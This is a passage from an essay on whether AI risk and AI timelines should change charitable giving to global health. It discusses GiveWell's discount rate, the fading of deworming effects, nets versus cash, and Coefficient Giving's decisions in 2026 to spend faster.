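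GiveWell then commissioned Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (2023), which draws on conversations with 15 experts and stakeholders and recommends 4.3 per cent. The increase comes mainly from a higher forecast of economic growth. The review keeps the 1.4 points for uncertainty, with low confidence, and notes that estimates of existential risk by groups close to effective altruism range from 0.1 to 2.3 per cent a year. It also finds that GiveWell assumes the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer when it sets the discount rate than when it measures the benefit of income. Using the second assumption for both would lower the rate to 2.3 per cent, and the 1.4-point allowance for upheaval would then make up more than half of it.

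In January 2026 The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of this review. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the evaluators supported GiveWell's refusal to discount for time alone but disagreed about how to discount health. Kuruc and colleagues also highlight a criticism of the 4 per cent rate, which GiveWell applies to percentage increases in income. If incomes grow by about 3 per cent a year, the same percentage increase is worth about 3 per cent more money each year, so discounting it at 4 per cent is like discounting a fixed sum of money at more than 7 per cent. GiveWell's rate is therefore not as far below those of other organisations as it looks.

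*Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) favours raising the rate from 4 to 4.3 per cent but finds the numbers behind the change enormously uncertain. *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) considers either rate reasonable and the difference hardly worth debating, because the right rate probably varies by at least that much between regions.

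The outcome of the debate now matters less for deworming than it did at the start. GiveWell (2025) no longer treats deworming as a high priority and intends to reduce its support over time, for reasons unrelated to AI. The grants take up a lot of staff time for the money involved, and worms have become much rarer in some places. In the Kenyan programme's surveys, the share of people with intestinal worms fell from about 32 per cent in 2012 to 6 per cent in 2021–22.

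The extra earnings from deworming may also fade before AI can interrupt them. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* calculates from the Kenyan surveys that the effect shrinks by 12 per cent a year, which would lower the forty-year total by 60 per cent. GiveWell thinks the apparent decline may be partly chance and lowered its estimate by only 10 per cent. If the effect did shrink by 12 per cent a year from year 8, more of the benefit would come early. A 3 per cent annual hazard would then leave 64 per cent of the smaller total, compared with 46 per cent of the total if the effect did not fade.

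### If AI goes well

A good outcome from AI could also make long-term aid pointless by making its recipients rich. A forum post on whether recent AI progress should change the plans of people in global health argues that anyone who expects AI to go well should be much less excited about deworming. One commenter objected that the gains from earlier technological revolutions took a long time to reach people far from the new technology. The important date is therefore when AI transforms aid recipients' lives, which could be long after it is built. The original poster answered that the Industrial Revolution had still probably done more to lift people out of poverty than any health programme.

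Rapid growth would not necessarily cancel the benefit of deworming. Suppose AI makes a dewormed child ten times richer as an adult, and she still earns 1.4 per cent more than she would have without the pills. On the logarithmic scale GiveWell uses to value income, a 1.4 per cent raise is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. On the steeper scale it uses to set its discount rate, the raise would be worth about a quarter as much to the richer person. Her benefit would vanish only if her income no longer depended on her own work, because machines did it all or the state paid everyone the same.

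A child's life saved now, by contrast, could become more valuable if AI goes well, because she might live longer and better than anyone now expects. Two commenters on the 2022 post about GiveWell's discount rate made this point. Suppose that in year 10 there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills her and a 10 per cent chance that it doubles the 50 years she has left. The first possibility lowers her expected lifespan by five years and the second raises it by five, so saving her life is still worth 60 years. If Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years replaced the doubling, saving her life would be worth far more.

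Both good and bad AI outcomes reduce the expected value of deworming. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills the child in year 10 and a 10 per cent chance that it makes her earnings irrelevant, the pills keep only about 81 per cent of their value. Someone who expects AI to transform the world, but isn't sure whether for better or worse, therefore has a clearer reason to prefer nets to deworming than someone who worries only about extinction.

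### Safety first and aid later

A catastrophe would cut short whatever aid achieves, which is a reason for a donor to deal with AI first and help the poor afterwards. If safety work completely removed a hazard of 3 per cent a year, each child saved by bed nets after that could expect 60 more years of life instead of 28, but the donor's $5 million would remove only a tiny part of that hazard.

The delay would also change who gets the help. Malaria mostly kills children under five, and in five years the girl will be eight. Nets bought then would mainly save children who have not been born yet. If the girl dies of malaria before then, no later gift can make up for her death. Cash is easier to postpone, since the woman could still receive her grant in five years. But at a hazard of 3 per cent a year, there would be a 14 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would prevent her from receiving it,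 and she would go without the money while she waited.

If the donor invested his money at 5 per cent a year while he waited, he could buy 28 per cent more nets after five years, assuming their price stayed the same. Given the 14 per cent chance that nobody is left to use them, the nets would save about 10 per cent more lives on average. The girl would get nothing from the extra nets, but someone who only counts lives might still choose to wait.

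Safety work can also come too late. If companies build a dangerous system in five years, research that takes six will not protect anyone from it. The girl loses far less if safety work misses this deadline than if she misses the chance of a net, though a donor who counts lives would reach the opposite conclusion from the same illustrative figures. The deadline therefore helps a donor who already favours safety work decide when to fund it, but gives the girl no new reason to want it funded first.

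Money for AI safety does not obviously do more good if AI is coming soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) advises donors to weigh both how likely each arrival date is and how much their money could achieve if AI came then. A donor who thinks AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within three years and an 80 per cent chance of arriving later should plan mainly for the early date only if the money would achieve more than four times as much in that case. It might achieve that much if few other people were working on the problem, but three years may be too short to train researchers or found an organisation.

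Some donors think short AI timelines are a reason to give aid sooner. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who had promised to give part of their income to charity, reasoned that if superintelligence went horribly, they would not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it went wonderfully, nobody would need their help as badly. They concluded that they should give to global health now. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might instead leave billions of people without work or savings while making investments more valuable, in which case a donor who had saved could do more good later.

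Maresca's outcome is possible, and a donor can keep some money back for it. But money kept for the future helps nobody if the catastrophe comes first, and it can't save today's small children. The Rethink Priorities post gives another reason not to wait until AI has settled down. If work in a field stops, its experts and resources move elsewhere and may not be available when donors want to resume. The same would happen to a network of people who deliver nets.

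A higher estimate of existential risk doesn't always favour earlier giving. In a thread titled *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, somebody from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, accepted that such an estimate could justify a much higher discount rate. But the two effects might cancel out if donors also expected to find better opportunities over time. Giving What We Can uses the British government's standard discount rate instead of trying to settle the question itself.

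### What funders are doing

The largest recent decision about the timing of aid was based more on expected funding than on AI risk. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell had committed $418 million in grants from all its donors in 2025. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge, made mainly because Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the coming years from its partner Good Ventures and other donors. It therefore wants to save lives while doing so is still relatively cheap, and to help charities grow enough to use the later money well.

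Rapid progress in AI is only a "secondary factor" in Coefficient Giving's case for spending on global health sooner. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid. If so, it makes sense to spend a fixed global health budget earlier. This argument assumes a good outcome, and Coefficient Giving's post does not mention that aid recipients might die in an AI catastrophe. Coefficient Giving is also expanding its work on the dangers of AI, as a separate programme.

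AI may also matter to this decision as a source of the money. Coefficient Giving says only that future funding depends on the value of some extremely volatile assets. Conrad (2026) reports in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that grantmakers are preparing for a wave of donations after the AI company Anthropic sells shares to the public. If the company succeeds, there could be far more money for nets, perhaps at a time when AI is also more dangerous.

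Coefficient Giving also lowered its standard for global health grants, so a programme now has to save a year of healthy life for $100 or less, rather than $50. With a single 10 per cent danger in year 10, the donor's illustrative nets cost $91 per year of life, so they would meet the new standard but not the old one. With a 3 per cent danger every year, they would cost about $180 and meet neither, if Coefficient Giving counted only the years a child could expect to live. A lasting danger could therefore change which health programmes it funds, even if no one moved the money to safety work because of it.

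On the donor's illustrative figures, moving the money would not have made the recipients better off. The extra $825 million would have cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.017 percentage points, roughly a seventh of the reduction a recipient would need in exchange for giving up a net.

In September, Coefficient Giving extended the faster spending to its whole global health programme for 2026 and 2027 (*We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving*, 2026). It admits that the expected money may never arrive, but thinks it about as likely that much more will arrive than it expects. If little arrives, charities that expanded in 2026 may have to shrink again, though the children they protected in the meantime would still have benefited.

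Coefficient Giving has also started to consider how AI might change the lives of the poor. Its *Request for Proposals*, which Mousa (2026) announced in June in *Coefficient Giving RFP*, offers $10 million to $30 million for work on global health and economic well-being in a world that AI has transformed, with particular attention to the poorest people. Applications are due by 21 August. The call describes several possible futures. AI might produce decades of medical discoveries in a few years, so that the main difficulty would be getting new treatments approved and delivered to the poor. It might make ending poverty technically possible without ensuring that anyone does it. Or it might automate call centres and software work, closing off a route by which poor countries have grown richer.

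The suggested projects include preparing poor countries to run clinical trials, studying how their governments could raise taxes if fewer people had jobs, and working out how estimates of cost-effectiveness should change if transformative AI is near. The last could cover whether to count a saved child's expected years of life in full. But the call excludes catastrophes and extinction, which belong to another of Coefficient Giving's funds, so the risk that AI will kill the child is considered separately from its other effects on the child's life.

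Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, thinks grantmakers outside AI are too interested in the coming money and have barely begun to plan for the technology. He recommends projects that would still be worth funding if AI arrived within a few years. One reader found it strange that anyone convinced AI was so close wouldn't consider working on it instead. Conrad agreed more grantmakers should consider it, but he expects few to switch, mainly because they know their own fields best.
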